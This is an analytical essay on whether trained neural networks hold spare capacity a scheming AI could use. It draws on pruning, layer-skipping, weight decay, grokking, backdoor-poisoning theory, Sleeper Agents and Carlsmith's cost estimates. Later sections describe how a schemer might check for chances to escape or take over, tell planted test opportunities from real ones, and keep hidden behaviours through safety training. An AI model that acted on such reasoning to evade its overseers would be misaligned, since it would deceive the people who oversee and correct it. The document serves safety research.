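If training gradually fills a model's storage, models trained on more text should be harder to compress. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found this for quantization. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, storing the weights at P bits after training raises the loss by

C · D^a / N^b · e^(−P/c)

where C, a, b and c are positive constants. With enough text, further training can therefore make the quantized model worse even while the original improves. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) estimates the exponent a at 0.53 for a family of models called Pythia, so ten times as much text would multiply the damage by 3.4.

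Two other results suggest that the amount of training text matters less. Li and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost about as much accuracy at 4 bits after short pretraining as after long pretraining. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and found that quantization error rose once the learning rate began to decay, largely independently of the amount of text. The Pythia estimate comes from successive stages of training, so the effect of more text is hard to separate from that of the decaying learning rate. But *Scaling Laws for Precision* also varied the amount of text between models, so I expect that text still has some effect, though a smaller and less regular one than the exponent suggests.

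There is less evidence on pruning. In experiments by Randrianantenaina and colleagues, raising sparsity from 50% to 70% increased the loss on web text by 0.20 nats for OPT-1.3B, 0.28 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.36 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The loss rose more in models trained on more text per parameter, which fits the idea that longer training leaves less to remove. But the models also differ in design, and three are too few to settle the question.

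### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Pruning can lower accuracy much more on hard problems than on easy ones in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model whose accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 3.1 on the harder MATH-500, and by 14.0 on AIME competition problems. Its reasoning also grew longer, including from 386 to 799 tokens on GSM8K.

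Part of the damage from pruning is that reasoning models often repeat themselves and never commit to an answer, even after reaching the right one (*To Reason but Not to Stop*, 2026). Accuracy also depends on the text used to estimate which weights matter. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) improved accuracy on maths and coding by up to 17% by using the model's own chains of thought. Some weights that look dispensable on ordinary text are evidently needed for reasoning.

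Removing layers produces an even clearer contrast. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers the originals had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing a solution or other text. Guessing explains part of this gap. For example, if the original model scores 70% and guessing yields 35%, a shortened model that keeps 90% of the original score keeps only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still well above 63.4%.

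More retraining helped only partly. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three shortened models on GSM8K problems and then tested them on new ones:

| Model | Original | Best score after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

A model that had lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens kept only 49% of the original model's score on GSM8K.

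Researchers removed one layer at a time to see which tasks a model could no longer do. They asked for the first token of the answer to simple arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Llama got many of them wrong without certain middle layers. It was answering without a chain of thought, so the errors did not come from losing track of written steps. In other models, removing a single layer led to unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before. The layers needed for arithmetic are therefore in use, even if they would appear surplus in a summarization test.

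### What the layers of Llama 3.1 70B do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied layers without permanently removing them, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their measurements used ten problems from GSM8K. They also cite an experiment by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test but a larger effect on maths.

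They first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop alone would be weak evidence that later layers contribute less, since the residual stream grows as layers add to it. But the direction of the outputs changes at the same point. Layers just before the middle mostly erase information from the stream, while later ones mostly strengthen what is already there.

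The layer-skipping experiment tests more directly whether layers build on each other. Csordás and colleagues ran the same text through the model twice, leaving out layer s the second time, and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

size of the change in the later layer's output / size of its original output

A value of 0 means the later layer's output is unchanged, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original output. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet affected the prediction of the next token about as much. The late layers are therefore important for the current token, but they work mostly independently of each other.

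In a second version, the experimenters skipped a layer only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. This is partly because later tokens can use the output of layer 70, for example, only in their own layers above 70, which leaves few layers to use it. The experiment also kept the text fixed, whereas in ordinary use the late layers help choose each word, and every layer can then use that word when processing later tokens.

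Csordás and colleagues studied what the late layers do by turning the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. From about the middle of the model, these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. The layers in the second half seem to refine the probabilities of the next token.

### Harder problems do not use more layers

A model that solves a problem step by step within one pass should need more layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer position weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1·4 + 2·3 + 3·2 + 4·1)/10 = 2, and if the effects are reversed, the score is 3.

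They calculated the score for maths problems of varying difficulty and for questions that require combining different numbers of facts, with 20 examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Within individual sums, later steps did not take place in later layers either.

Larger models also seem to spread similar work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, though they tested only this pair of models. Across 132 open models, deeper ones performed better after accounting for width, so the extra layers are useful even if they add no new kind of computation.

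The pattern has exceptions. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and it starts combining information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for sums with more steps, but fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic barely had this effect. The usual way of training language models may therefore be responsible for the unused capacity, and a different method could change that.

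### Estimates of effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended these measurements to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (December 2025). They define effective depth as the point where a model switches from building up features to refining its prediction. Effective depth was roughly the same share of all layers across model sizes. It was no greater in versions trained to write long chains of thought, and it hardly changed between common-sense questions, GSM8K and competition maths. Reasoning models therefore seem to improve by writing more, rather than by using more of their depth for each token.

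The number of layers left over depends heavily on the measure. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K:

| Where refinement is taken to begin | Layers after that point |
|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen the residual stream on average | 17 |
| The gap to the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 6 |
| The five likeliest tokens overlap by more than 30% with the final five | 4 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One measure puts the effective depth of a 28-layer model at 7% on GSM8K and 89% on competition maths. The finding that effective depth doesn't grow with difficulty is more reliable than any particular estimate of the number of spare layers.

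### Easy tokens finish early

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) appears to disagree. The study used existing decoders, one for each layer, to record the layer at which the model's eventual choice first ranked at the top. In two 32-layer models, words such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at closer to layer 20. For facts that take three tokens to state, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

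Early predictions of common words can be correct by chance. More than three quarters of Pythia's predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, so the model will often be right about "the" before it has processed the context. But Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the layer at which the final prediction moved into first place for the last time, a measure that excludes chance successes that later layers replace.

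The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues compare tokens that are easy or hard to predict, while Csordás and colleagues compare problems with few or many steps. A difficult maths problem still contains many easy tokens, and a model can spread its reasoning across the tokens it writes. Together, the results suggest that models have spare serial steps on easy tokens but few on the first word of an obscure fact. Whether a model could use these spare steps for scheming depends on how many consecutive steps scheming requires.

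### What removal tests miss

Average loss is a poor measure of rare abilities. If a model needs an ability for only one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights raised the average loss by 0.007 nats, which is 1,400 times as much and still looks negligible. Benchmarks also cover few rare abilities, and Randrianantenaina and colleagues warn that theirs don't fully capture reasoning, open-ended writing, calibration or safety. Pruning could therefore destroy many rarely used abilities without anyone noticing. A scheming model's plans for an opportunity that has not yet come would be among the hardest to detect through average loss or benchmarks.

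Because of self-repair, in which backup components partly make up for a missing attention head, tests that remove one component at a time overstate how much of a network can be removed. Suppose a head raises the score of the right answer by 1, and a backup adds 0.7 when that head is missing. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, and removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 1. Self-repair also complicates the layer-skipping results, because a later layer may change its output to compensate for a missing layer even if it does not normally depend on that layer.

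Retraining also hides what the removed weights originally did. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 21 when Randrianantenaina and colleagues adjusted the remaining weights during pruning, and 463 when they did not. Most of the removed weights had contributed to the model's predictions, and the remaining weights had to take over part of that contribution.

### Redundant, idle or neither

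Few of these findings point to idle computation.

| What engineers can remove or skip | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that helped ResNet-50 find a solution | Redundant | Other weights can take over their work during gradual pruning |
| 50–90% of a language model's weights, with retraining | Partly redundant | Retraining restores some of the performance but not all |
| The last bits of each weight | Neither | They add precision to existing computation |
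| Layers whose loss affects arithmetic but not summaries | Neither | Some tasks need them |
| Late layers of Llama 3.1 70B | Neither | They refine the current prediction |
| Late layers on easy tokens | Partly redundant | They run, but mostly confirm a choice already made |
| Backup attention heads | Redundant | They compensate when another head is missing |
| The first 10% of LLaMA-7B's weights | Possibly idle | Removing them has no measurable cost |

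The last row is the best candidate for spare capacity. Pruner-Zero, a method that leaves the remaining weights unchanged, also removes 10% of LLaMA-7B's weights, about 650 million, without raising its perplexity. Some of these weights may serve rare inputs, but many probably add almost nothing to a neuron's sum and so are effectively unused, even though the neuron itself is active.

These weights are also scattered through the network. This kind of pruning removes individual connections, so a neuron typically loses some of its inputs and keeps working with the rest. If training used the removable connections for a schemer's reasoning, the results would feed into neurons that already serve other functions, and could interfere with those functions.

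## Whether training removes computation the task does not need

Engineers can delete about a tenth of LLaMA-7B's weights without measurable harm, so training doesn't remove everything a network could do without. The fourth premise of the spare-room argument is the stronger claim that training exerts little pressure against a schemer's extra reasoning. This depends on whether the reasoning runs on training inputs and whether less computation could do the same job.

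### What weight decay does to an unused weight

Only weight decay changes a weight that never affects the training loss. In AdamW, the version of Adam that developers usually choose for language models, each step multiplies such a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. After t steps, the fraction that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. Half of it is left after about 23,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the 100,000 steps, 22% of the weight remains.

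Computation the task does not use fades faster than its individual weights. A hidden unit affects the output through the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so if each shrinks to 5% of its original size, the effect shrinks to 0.25%. A chain that passes through four weight matrices would keep only 0.0006% of its strength. The rescaling between transformer layers does not prevent this, because it applies to the whole residual stream at once, so a fading contribution still shrinks relative to everything else.

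In a real network, few weights have a gradient of exactly zero. Many receive small gradients of random sign, which Adam scales up to steps of ordinary size. With the settings above, these random steps alone would give a weight a typical size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.04. That is not small for a large model, so an unused weight may not be recognizable by its size. The part of the weight's value that came from earlier training still decays at the same rate, so noise gradually overwrites the computation it was part of.

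### Weights in occasional use

A weight that the task needs settles where the pull of the data balances the decay. With plain gradient descent, suppose the loss around the weight's best value w* has curvature h. The balance point is then

w = w* · h / (h + λ)

A weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight with a curvature of 1 to 91% of its best value, and one with a curvature of 0.01 to 9%. Weight decay can therefore nearly remove a weight that is only slightly useful.

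Adam can be much more effective at preserving rarely used weights, because it divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives a gradient only on rare inputs, and those gradients always increase it. With common settings for Adam's running averages (0.9 and 0.95), each such input raises the weight by a total of about six times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Weight decay then takes about 3,000 steps to undo the increase. If each step processes a million tokens, one relevant token in three billion could be enough to maintain the weight.

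That is the best case, since gradients from other inputs would usually overwhelm such a rare signal. Still, weight decay may preserve computation that training uses only rarely, though the same effect would not protect computation that training never uses.

Weight decay may not remove redundant computation, because spreading the same computation across several weights can lower the penalty, as in minimum-norm regression, or leave it unchanged, as among condensed ReLU neurons.

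### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

Computation that runs on every training input can also be unnecessary, if less computation would give the same answers. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later. Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. A network can memorize the answer to each training problem, or it can learn a rule that also works for new problems.

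In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking by the efficiency of circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) summarizes the explanation as a competition between a memorizing circuit that forms quickly and a generalizing circuit that forms slowly but needs smaller weights. The memorizing circuit has to store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. The generalizing circuit's weights don't have to grow with the number of examples, so it is more efficient once the dataset is large enough.

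The memorizing and generalizing circuits add to the same output. Once the training loss is low, the network can shift output from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one without changing its training answers, and weight decay favours the shift because it reduces the sum of the squared weights. The shift can be complete when a circuit's output is the product of two weights. The smallest sum of squares that gives an output of 1 is then 2, with both weights equal to 1, and this minimum is proportional to the output. If the memorizing circuit needs three such pairs to do the same job, its sum is 6, so each unit of output that moves to the generalizing circuit reduces the total by 4. The reduction per unit stays the same until the memorizing circuit contributes nothing. In a circuit with only one layer of weights, the sum would instead grow with the square of the output, and the total would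 be smallest with a quarter of the output still coming from the memorizing circuit.

Nanda and colleagues, also in 2023, analyzed a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers as waves of several frequencies. The circuit that used these waves to generalize formed gradually, well before the network did better on new examples. The sudden improvement came in a phase they called clean-up, when weight decay removed the memorizing circuit that had been interfering with the generalizing circuit's output.

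Grokking can also be reversed. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on far fewer examples, the network could lose its ability to solve new ones. Memorizing so few examples took smaller weights than implementing the rule, so weight decay favoured the memorizing circuit. This makes efficiency a better explanation of grokking than a general tendency to learn rules.

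Clean-up is the clearest evidence that training can remove a working circuit merely because another one does the same job with smaller weights. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Grokking experiments often use a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which shrink an unused weight to 5% of its size in about 3,000 steps instead of 100,000. They also pass through the same small dataset thousands of times. Weight decay is also not the only possible cause of grokking. Song and Ye cite one study of grokking without explicit regularization and another that explains grokking as a late change from lazy training to feature learning.

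A schemer, a model that does well on its tasks only because of a distant goal, resembles a network that has memorized its answers in that a more direct mechanism could produce the same training behaviour. But weight decay can only shift output to a circuit that already exists, at least in part. In the grokking experiments, fitting the training data builds the generalizing circuit while the network still relies mostly on the memorizing one. A schemer might have no such partly built alternative. Removing its extra reasoning would also have to shrink the weights enough to matter, and that reasoning may take up a far smaller share of the weights than thousands of memorized answers do.

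### Networks with room to memorize that learn the rule first

Weight decay has nothing to clean up if training never builds the unnecessary circuit. One might expect a network to memorize first whenever it has room to. Song and Ye tested this on small two-layer transformers, with widths from 10 to 1,000, which learned to divide modulo a prime number p. (Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 leaves a remainder of 3.)

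Song and Ye first measured how much random data their networks could store, using a method adapted from Morris and colleagues. They found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, well below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found. For p = 113, there are 12,656 division problems, and the networks trained on half of them. The answers to those training problems would carry about 43,000 bits if they were random, so at 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to memorize them all.

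For several primes, the smallest networks that solved both the training problems and the held-out problems were slightly too small to store a list of answers, so they must have learned something more compact. Many larger networks, which had room for the list, also solved the held-out problems as soon as they fitted the training data. Capacity alone therefore didn't determine when grokking began.

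Song and Ye propose that the outcome depends on which solution a network learns faster. They measured memorization speed separately from generalization by training each network on random answers with the same information content as the training set and counting the passes through the data until it got 99% of them right. They measured generalization speed by counting the passes until a network solved 99% of the held-out division problems. The table shows the results of their fitted formulas for p = 113.

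| Parameters | Share of capacity the answers would fill | Passes to generalize | Passes to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 50% | 240 | 6,800 |
| 243,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 552,000 | 10% | 40 | 14 |

A network with twice the necessary capacity would learn the rule long before it finished memorizing. Larger networks do both faster, but memorization speeds up more because its duration depends exponentially on the share of capacity that the data fill. Memorization finishes first only when the network has more than four times the capacity it needs. These numbers are rough. A separate fit by Song and Ye gives memorization times of about 3,100 and 37 passes for the top and bottom rows.

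The size at which grokking began rose with the crossing point (rank correlation 0.988 across ten primes). Consistent grokking, meaning a delay in all ten training runs at a given size, typically began about 32% below the crossing point.

The formulas also predict that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size will grok consistently. Larger primes mean more training problems, which take longer to memorize, and networks big enough to memorize them quickly also learn the rule quickly. The experiments still produced five cases of consistent grokking at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the cut-off is approximate. Its 95% interval is 149 to 193.

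With enough data, even a large surplus of capacity does not make a network memorize first. But on a fixed dataset, surplus capacity speeds up learning the unnecessary solution more than learning the useful one, as the bottom row of the table shows. For scheming, spare capacity for a schemer's reasoning would therefore not be enough for training to produce it, and the relative speed of learning could matter more than the spare capacity. Nobody has measured how fast a model would learn to scheme compared with learning to pursue its trained goal directly.

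Accuracy alone would not reveal whether a network that generalizes without delay had memorized some of its examples along the way. Song and Ye also tried different depths, but could compare the predicted and actual start of grokking in only two cases, too few to draw a conclusion. Their results therefore concern surplus width and storage, and do not show what surplus serial steps do.

### How an attacker can use spare capacity

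Someone who supplies the right training data can add a behaviour to a network using capacity that training would otherwise leave unused. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that have a wrong label and contain a trigger, such as a particular mark in an image. The trained model works normally unless the input contains the trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when such an attack is possible for classifiers with two labels.

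Their answer depends on what they call memorization capacity, which is defined for a type of classifier, a distribution of normal inputs and the correct labels for those inputs. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some setting of the classifier produces those labels and still labels normal inputs correctly with probability 1. It measures how many arbitrary extra behaviours the classifier can add while still doing the task, so it is a form of surplus relative to the function, unlike the number of bits per parameter that random data can fill.

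A classifier with two weights makes this concrete. It answers + or − according to the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Normal inputs are (1, 0), with the label +, and (−1, 0), with the label −. Any positive w₁ classifies both correctly, and w₂ can take any value because x₂ is always zero. The trigger sets x₂ to 1 and leaves the true label unchanged. An attacker adds the example (−1, 1) with the wrong label +. The weights (1, 2) fit all three examples, since −1 + 2 is positive. This classifier is correct on all normal inputs but wrong on a negative input with the trigger. The memorization capacity here is at least 1, because the weights can be chosen to give (−1, 1) either label without changing the labels of normal inputs.

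The attack fails if normal inputs fill the whole square where x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1, and the correct label is still the sign of x₁. The point (−1, 1) is then a normal input that the classifier must label −. Even a small second weight causes errors. For example, weights of (1, 0.1) give the input (−0.05, 1) the label + instead of −. Normal inputs vary in every direction of the input space, so the memorization capacity is zero.

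Manoj and Blum prove both halves in general, for sets of inputs that the attacker can reach by adding an allowed trigger to normal ones. If the memorization capacity for these sets is at least 1, then some trigger and enough planted examples make the attack succeed against any learner that fits its training data perfectly. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success. The number of planted examples needed depends on the complexity of the classifier and how reliable the attack should be, but not on the amount of normal data, so the planted examples can make up a tiny fraction of a large training set.

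More surplus capacity allows more attacks. If a linear classifier has 100 inputs but normal data vary in only 60 directions, its memorization capacity is at least 40, and an attacker could plant 40 different triggers at once. When the surplus is large enough, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused.

The danger can remain even when normal data covers every possible input. Manoj and Blum describe a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 whose label can switch between + and − up to d times. If the correct labels switch only s times, the classifier can use two spare switches to change the label at a single point, which normal data would almost never include. Each such change takes two switches, so the memorization capacity is at least half of d − s, rounded down.

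These theorems describe what a learner does with examples planted by an attacker. Without those examples, nothing in the two-weight classifier's training data pushes w₂ towards 2. Plain gradient descent leaves w₂ at its random starting value, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. A positive memorization capacity therefore means that the classifier could hold a hidden behaviour, not that ordinary training would produce one. A schemer would have to arise without an attacker, from training data that reward good performance.

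Limiting the size of the weights makes a hidden behaviour harder to fit. Suppose the classifier's output must be at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. The normal inputs require only w₁ = 1, but the planted example also requires w₂ = 2, which raises the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 2.24. If the trigger changes x₂ by only 0.1, w₂ has to be 20. Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if the trigger is small and there are enough planted examples, no weight vector within the limit that suits the normal data can fit the whole training set. This failure reveals that something is wrong with the training set. Weight decay is a weaker constraint than a fixed limit, because enough planted examples can outweigh the penalty.

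### Hidden behaviours in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether hidden behaviours in language models persist through safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well except when a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their training process. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely.

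The two-weight classifier helps explain why further training can have so little effect. Once the planted example is removed, the normal inputs give w₂ no gradient. While the data hold w₁ at 1, the hidden behaviour lasts until weight decay has reduced w₂ from 2 to 1, which takes 23,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Safety training often uses far fewer steps and a much lower learning rate. In 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same weight decay would shrink w₂ by only 0.1%. Language models are more complicated because their safety training also changes weights that the hidden behaviour shares with other computation, which can damage the behaviour by accident.

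Hidden behaviours may survive safety training more often in larger models partly because extra capacity lets them overlap less with the rest of the model, so the training is less likely to disturb them. But larger models also learn more precise triggers and reason better, and comparing model sizes doesn't separate these explanations.

Later studies have had mixed results on whether hidden behaviours persist. Ordinary safety training removed some of them, including ones triggered by news from after the model's training period. Behaviours with this more abstract trigger were easier to remove than those with simple triggers, but the difference was smaller in a larger model. Other experiments found that installing a simple hidden behaviour took about the same number of planted documents in small and large models, even though the large models had also seen far more normal text. This fits Manoj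 and Blum's result that the number of planted examples matters, rather than their share of the data.

Manoj and Blum prove that if a learner knows every possible trigger and has enough data, it can defeat the attacker by training against the worst trigger for each example. This training either produces a resistant classifier or fails visibly, which exposes the planted examples. On images of handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of planted examples, as predicted. Language model developers have no list of possible triggers, so they can train only against the bad behaviour they manage to provoke.

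### Whether trained transformers contain unused machinery

These results bear on a dispute among people who study scheming. Skeptics argue that trained transformers contain no complex machinery that training does not use. A transformer learns science from scientific papers and French from French text, so what it stores depends on its data. A plan that stays dormant until the model recognizes that training is over would be complex machinery that no data had shaped, so skeptics don't expect to find one in a model of any size.

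People who take scheming more seriously have given two replies. The first is that the argument rules out too much. They argue that any behaviour that appears in deployment but not in training must come from machinery that training didn't use, and models plainly behave differently in new situations. The second is that a schemer's machinery would be in constant use, because its main part would be the ability to choose actions by how well they serve a goal. During training, the schemer would use this ability to choose good performance, because that serves its goal at the time. Later, it could use the same ability to choose something else.

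Transformers can contain complex machinery that ordinary prompts do not activate, contrary to the skeptics' claim. The models in *Sleeper Agents* had such machinery for inserting security flaws, and it survived a good deal of further training. The claim has much more support when limited to what ordinary training builds. Gradient descent cannot assemble a circuit that affects no training output, random starting weights are very unlikely to contain a complicated one, and weight decay erodes any that exist. The idle parts that researchers have found, such as silent hidden units and removable connections, look simple. Saying that ordinary training leaves no complex idle machinery is still too strong, because tests based on average loss would miss most machinery that matters only in rare situations.

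A new behaviour does not always need unused machinery, as the grokking experiments show. A transformer that has learned to divide modulo 113 correctly answers 6,328 problems it never saw in training, using the same circuit that solves the training problems.

This example supports the other reply because it shows that machinery in constant use can produce behaviour that training never tested. Weight decay would not erase a general ability to pursue goals, because the model needs it for its tasks. Much of the knowledge that a schemer would use is also in regular use. Training text contains many people who deceive each other, and a model has to represent their reasoning to predict what they write. However, the example does not show that training would attach these abilities to a distant goal. Division has a single rule that fits the training problems well and extends to the rest, whereas a distant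 goal is only one of many goals that would lead to good performance. Clean-up also shows that constant use does not fully protect a circuit from removal, since the memorizing circuit was in use until the rule displaced it.

A scheming model might use some of its computation only for scheming. For example, it has to check whether an opportunity to act has arrived, and during training the right answer is always no. If the check has its own weights, training can correct it for saying yes too early but never for missing a real opportunity. A fixed "no" would work just as well with smaller weights, so weight decay would gradually remove the ability to recognize a real opportunity. This pressure disappears if the check relies on a general understanding of situations that the model also needs for its ordinary work.

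Overseers could weaken the pressure by planting false opportunities during training. A schemer that falls for one reveals itself, and training then penalizes the behaviour. The penalty could teach the model to stop scheming, or it could teach the model to tell false opportunities from real ones, much as some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to recognize their triggers more precisely. The model's check for real opportunities would then receive a gradient of its own, and weight decay alone would no longer remove it.

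## What scheming would cost a network of fixed size

A network runs the same layers on every input whether it schemes or not, so the extra reasoning does not make it slower. But that reasoning can make the network worse at its task by taking up steps and width it could have used for the task.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith argues that schemers have to do three kinds of extra reasoning: work out that doing well in training serves their goal, check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and avoid getting caught if they choose to undermine human control before then. He estimates the computation needed only for the decision to do well. He assumes that the network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, that the decision takes at least ten steps, and that the model starts the task only after deciding. The decision then uses around 10/10,000, or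 0.1%, of the computation available for the task.

Scheming may also save some parameters. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, so training can settle on one that is simple to specify. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats this as a major advantage, because a schemer doesn't have to store what training rewards and can work it out each time from its general knowledge. Carlsmith thinks the saving is small, since any capable model needs concepts such as honesty anyway and only has to point its goal at one of them. He puts the saving at no more than a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%, and some of his other rough calculations put it at about 100 parameters.

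The share of computation lost is therefore at least 1,000 times the share of parameters saved. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but that other factors, such as how early developers stop training, could have much larger effects than either.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of these effects. In Carlsmith's network, ten steps take up one layer, which holds about 0.1% of the parameters. If losing the steps does as much harm as losing the layer, the loss of a trillion-parameter model rises by about 0.000012 nats per token. The simpler goal lowers the loss by about 0.000000012 nats. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, stopping training 0.06% early would do as much harm as the schemer's decision.

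A difference this small would not show up in a comparison between two finished models, but gradient descent can act on much smaller ones. In the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, small models stored facts after 1,000 exposures. A fact that appears 1,000 times in 15 trillion tokens and saves 5 nats each time lowers the average loss by only 0.0000000003 nats. A model can learn such a fact through many small changes that each lower the loss. To remove a schemer's detour, training would need a similar series of small improvements leading to a model that pursues the task directly, and such a series may not exist. Whether an increase in loss falls within the slack therefore depends on more than its size.

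### The same estimate at today's depths

Current models have far fewer than 1,000 layers, so ten serial steps are a larger share of their total. The table shows that share. Carlsmith's figures give about ten steps per layer. A stricter count gives two per transformer layer, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part that follows.

| Layers | At ten steps per layer | At two steps per layer |
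|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Carlsmith's example) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 80 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 32 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.1% | 15.6% |

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the same conversion gives a rise in loss of 0.002 to 0.011 nats. Removing a fifth of LLaMA-7B's weights raised its loss by 0.007 nats, so an increase of this size is measurable. The conversion may underestimate the effect on tasks that depend on long chains of steps, since deleting a single middle layer can ruin a model's arithmetic.

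Depth has also grown slowly. In the experiments by Dey and colleagues, the best depth only doubled, from 16 to 32 layers, while the number of parameters rose 30-fold. *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have computation graphs less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The depth of a computation graph is the number of operations a model must carry out in sequence between input and output. This increase in depth has at most halved the share of steps that a ten-step decision would take up.

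### Running the reasoning alongside the task

These figures assume that no part of the network works on the task while the network makes the decision. Carlsmith notes that his estimate may not hold if the model can do some of the reasoning in parallel with useful work. If the decision occupies 1% of the units in each layer while the rest work on the task, the share of the 32-layer model's computation it uses falls from 3.1–15.6% to 0.03–0.16%, which is equivalent to an increase in loss of 0.00002 to 0.0001 nats.

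Reasoning about whether to scheme in parallel with the task creates a different problem for the schemer. If the rest of the network does the task without waiting for the decision, and the decision never affects the output, gradient descent does nothing to preserve the reasoning. Weight decay then gradually removes it, even though it runs on every input.

As a compromise, the network could prepare its answer in the usual way while deciding in parallel whether to give it or do something else, and use the decision only near the end. The decision would then have many layers in which to finish, and a wrong decision would raise the loss, so training would correct it. Deciding in parallel saves steps, but it makes the decision easier to replace with a constant, because the right decision throughout training is always to give the answer. A network that gives the answer unconditionally performs equally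 well and needs fewer weights.

Current models have spare steps on easy tokens, but these come after the model has settled on a word, and a decision that guides the task has to be made before then. A schemer could use late layers to plan for the rest of a text, but the plan would reach the early layers of later tokens only by influencing a word the model wrote.

### Deciding once and remembering

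Some alignment researchers consider all these estimates too high because a model would not need to make the decision again each time. After reaching the conclusion a few times during training, the model would store it, so the computation needed to reach it would be spread over the whole of a very long training process. They add that a rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover" is tiny compared with everything else a capable model represents, so regularization could hardly remove it without also removing most of the model's knowledge.

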